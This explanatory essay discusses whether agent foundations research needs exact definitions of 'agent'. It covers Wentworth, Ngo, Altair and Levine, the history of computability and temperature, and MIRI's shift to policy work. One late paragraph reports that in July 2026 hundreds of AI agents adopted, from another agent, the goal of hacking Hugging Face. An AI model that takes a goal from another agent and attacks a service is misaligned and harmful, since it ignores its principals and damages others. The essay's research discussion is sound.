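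A definition of "agent" could come under the same pressure. Wentworth wants to inspect trained systems for internal optimisers with goals their makers didn't intend. Suppose a company tests for such optimisers by looking for a stored world model, and adjusts its training until the test finds none. The resulting system might not plan, or it might plan without storing a world model, as Flint's program does.

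According to Wentworth, the test of a true name is showing, both mathematically and empirically, that whatever satisfies it also has the other properties people expect. "Maximises some utility function" fails because a stone satisfies it but has hardly any of the other properties of an agent. "Brings about an outcome that was very unlikely by default" fails because a bottle cap satisfies it but lacks the other properties people expect of an optimiser.

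This is a good reason to distrust a rough definition when someone is training systems against it. But it doesn't show that an exact definition exists, or that safety is impossible without one. Wentworth admits that competitive markets and reputation largely solved the problem of bad nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of either. The one-time pad, a method of encryption that uses each random key only once, seemed obviously secure long before anyone could prove it. He answers that people also got markets and encryption wrong many times, often disastrously, and that with powerful AI they might not notice a mistake until it was too late.

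### Momentum or fitness

Some concepts may not have a true name. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*. He used it for a mindset he doubted, in which intelligence is more like momentum than evolutionary fitness.

Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but nobody can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Ngo thought this was because fitness depends on almost everything about the organism and its surroundings, not because biologists hadn't yet found the equation. He suspected that intelligence was similar, since it looks messy in people, animals and neural networks.

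Ngo applied this to describing people as agents with beliefs and goals. The description works well in everyday life, but AI safety researchers extend it to minds far more capable than ours. This might be like using Newton's physics where relativity applies, which gives good answers except in extreme cases, or like a caveman using his intuitions about falling objects to reason about outer space. Ngo said he was explaining his position more than justifying it, and he didn't claim that the ideas he associated with the mindset were all false.

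One reply compared two groups of early astronomers. The first insists that planets follow a simple rule and guesses that they move in circles, while the second says nature is too complicated for simple rules. The first group is wrong about circles, but whoever discovers the true orbits will be following its approach, because the second group has no reason to keep looking. Ngo agreed about planets but answered that the comparison assumes an easy subject. In studying why start-ups succeed, he argued, the second group can make progress by experiment while the first writes elegant equations based on false simplifications.

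Fitness is also a less one-sided example than it seems, because biologists do have exact mathematics about it. If offspring inherit a trait unchanged, an equation that George Price published in 1970 gives the change in its average from one generation to the next as

Cov(w, z) / average w

where z is the trait, w is the number of offspring, and Cov is their covariance, a measure of how far they vary together. Suppose half the finches in a population have beaks 10 millimetres deep and leave three offspring each, and the rest have 8-millimetre beaks and leave one. The covariance is 1 and the average number of offspring is 2, so the average beak grows by 0.5 millimetres, from 9 to 9.5. The equation is exact, but someone has to count the offspring first. A theory of agents might be similar, with exact theorems about what follows from a system's goals and abilities and no formula for finding them.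 The world-model theorems already have this form, because the experimenter supplies the goal.

Wentworth thinks that concepts often look messy only because nobody has found the right formulation. As an undergraduate he told his adviser that biology was too messy for some of their research goals, and he now believes he was wrong. He accepts that the failure of many able people with strong incentives to find a clean formulation would be evidence of real messiness. A commenter worried that his view is hard to refute, because one can always blame a failure on starting with the wrong concepts.

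According to the wiki page, people disagree even about what the disagreement is. One reviewer of Ngo's argument thought that entirely rejecting realism about rationality would hardly change how valuable they consider this kind of research. That seems reasonable, since someone could doubt that agency has a simple theory and still want to know which arguments about it fail.

In a comment on Altair's essay, Ngo says his position has changed dramatically and he now endorses something very close to what he once criticised. He thinks researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he adds that the principles of agency are "scale-free", so evidence about economies and political systems can help with AI. He states his new view in these comments but doesn't answer his earlier argument about fitness.

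*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* (2026) suggests that the field's goal is so remote that no progress makes it feel closer, and that the question may be badly posed. But it concedes that nobody has a principled refutation, and that people simply fail and give up. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, drops the search for properties that all agents share. He treats words such as "memory" as compressed descriptions that people choose because they help with prediction in a particular context. On this view, an economist and a biologist can use different definitions without either being wrong. The programmer who wants to inspect a neural network would then need a definition suited to that task, which is a smaller problem but still a hard one.

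### Computability and life

The history of computability is the best case for putting definitions first, and Altair relies on it heavily. But people used algorithms for thousands of years without defining the word. Around 300 BC, Euclid described a method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and anyone could check that it worked.

Mathematicians needed a definition of "procedure" when they wanted to prove that something was impossible. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any given statement of logic is valid. Describing such a procedure would be enough to show that one exists, but proving that none exists requires saying what counts as a procedure. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each gave a definition in 1936 and used it to prove that no such procedure exists. The two definitions look very different but cover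 exactly the same functions, which helped persuade people that they were correct.

Altair wrote in his essay that Turing wanted to understand computation to build better computers. Two commenters doubted this, and one recalled from a biography that Turing developed his theory to answer Hilbert's question. Altair replied that he wasn't very confident of his version. The correction matters because Turing needed his definition to answer a specific question, so he could tell when it was good enough. He also avoided the circularity, because he produced the definition and its first important theorem together.

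Researchers may be able to show that one particular program plans without a general definition of planning. The theorem Altair hopes for covers every policy that performs well enough, so it needs a general definition. But the definitions of "agent" haven't converged as Church's and Turing's definitions of computability did. A critic of Altair's essay suggested that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory, and that people remember it because it worked out so well.

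By contrast, biologists discovered the structure of DNA and worked out the genetic code without an agreed definition of life. They still don't have one. NASA uses "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", which fits mules poorly, since sterile animals can't pass on their genes. But biologists had plenty of organisms that everybody agreed were alive, and could define narrower terms, such as "cell", as they needed them.

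The lack of a definition matters more when biologists examine something unfamiliar. In 1976, NASA's Viking landers added nutrients to Martian soil to see if anything would consume them and give off gas. Gas appeared, the result the experimenters had expected from living things. But another instrument found no convincing sign of organic molecules in the soil, and most scientists concluded that ordinary chemistry had produced the gas.

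A psychologist studying human decisions can make progress without a definition of "agent", like the biologists studying undisputed organisms. A programmer who wants to know whether an unfamiliar neural network contains an agent is more like the Viking scientists. Science doesn't always need definitions first, but it is much more plausible that it needs them for detecting agents and for proving things about all agents, two of the main goals of agent foundations research.

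### Measuring in the meantime

Levine writes that "pending a definition, one can still measure". His example is an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the system completes about half the time. On a set of software tasks, the time horizon of the best systems has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster recently. By May 2026, it had grown from a few seconds to about sixteen hours.

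Levine notes that the time-horizon measure tracks behaviour without specifying what a goal or a belief is. That makes it useful for following progress, but it measures ability rather than agency. A huge look-up table that produced the right code would have the same time horizon as a system that produced the same code by planning. A person who can't program would do badly on the tasks even though they have goals.

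The history of temperature is encouraging for Levine's approach, because people used thermometers for some two hundred years before Lord Kelvin defined temperature in a way that didn't depend on any particular substance. But a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer marked to agree at the freezing and boiling points of water differ by several degrees halfway between. Before Kelvin's definition, people could choose a liquid for convenience, but they had no deeper reason to call one reading correct.

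Measuring something before defining it is riskier when someone optimises for the measurement. Levine gives the example of a content recommender that is supposed to benefit its users. If nobody defines "benefit" and the company measures time spent on the platform, content that leaves people angry or addicted can score well.

He also describes how designers can repair a definition by using it. Suppose they build a program to prove inequalities, and a mathematician finds that it has correctly proved a weaker statement than the one she wanted. The designers then improve their definition of the task. These repairs break the circularity in the original argument, as long as somebody notices the failures and can tolerate them.

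### Other reasons for slow progress

Some problems remain unsolved even where everyone agrees on the definitions. Levine poses one about extracting a world model from an agent's choices. The existing theorem assumes that the experimenter can learn the exact probability of each action. He asks how many observations the experimenter would need if each one showed only a single action the agent took. Every term in this question is defined, so the difficulty is mathematical. The problem of embedded agents is less clear-cut. Altair postpones it because it seems substantially harder, but it seems harder partly because nobody knows how to define such agents.

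The field is also very small. Altair suggests that it might succeed with as many researchers as nuclear physics or cosmology had. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, he compares his work to starting a PhD without an adviser or teammates, and estimates that he is at the level of a student halfway through the first semester of graduate mathematics. He thinks that one more person would usually do more good by helping to slow down AI than by joining him. The shortage of people surely slows the work, but it doesn't explain why the existing definitions disagree, and more researchers might just propose more definitions.

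A third explanation is that the field has too little contact with experiment. Altair says he finds it hard to think of an experiment relevant to his work. He thinks he already has enough information about agents and needs to understand it better. He also argues that the powerful agents he cares about don't exist yet, that building them to study them would be too dangerous, and that existing AI models don't show the phenomenon.

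The longest reply to Altair's essay disputes nearly all of this. Its writer points out that researchers can study people and run cheap experiments on AI models that are somewhat agent-like, and argues that if a theory of agency doesn't apply to either, there is little reason to trust it about the first powerful AI systems. The writer adds that we remember elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the much larger amount that never did. Another commenter answers that most experiments are forgotten too, and that thought experiments and mathematics gave science some of its most important ideas, including relativity and Turing machines. The first writer replies that scientists then tested such ideas against observations.

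Altair clarified that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality and wants his theory to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but he doesn't have a theory to test yet. This is a fair answer about his own theorem, but experiments can help with definitions even before anyone has a theorem. For example, MacDermott and colleagues' experiments showed that their measure of goal-directedness can rank another utility function above an agent's true reward. Cole Wyeth, who studied the embedded versions of AIXI, gave another example in the same discussion. He had predicted that language models would be reasonably good, without extra training, at predicting data drawn from Solomonoff's mixture of all computer programs. He reports that they are, though he calls the connection to theory very loose.

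Altair's claim that existing models don't show the phenomenon has also become less plausible since August 2025. According to Levine, in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Another AI agent had given them this goal, and investigators could read transcripts of their reasoning. These may not be the ideal agents of the theory, but a definition that can't be applied to them would be hard to defend.

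The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, made agent foundations its focus in 2013, moved to more engineering-heavy research between 2017 and 2020, and then made policy and communications its top priority. Malo Bourgon (2024) explained in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the institute thought AI alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. The members of its agent foundations team left in mid-2024 to continue as independent researchers. That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that progress had come "far too slowly to prevent disaster" and called for an international effort by governments to suspend the most advanced AI research.

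Their departure doesn't show that the research was misguided. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee said that, in their personal opinion, the team had been "a slam dunk at the time" and many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. MIRI's stated reason concerns the speed of alignment research as a whole, including work that doesn't depend on a definition of "agent". People could accept that reason whether they think the main obstacle is vague definitions, the mathematics or a shortage of researchers. By MIRI's forecast, a definition that takes decades to find would come too late for the purpose MIRI wanted it for, whatever caused the delay.
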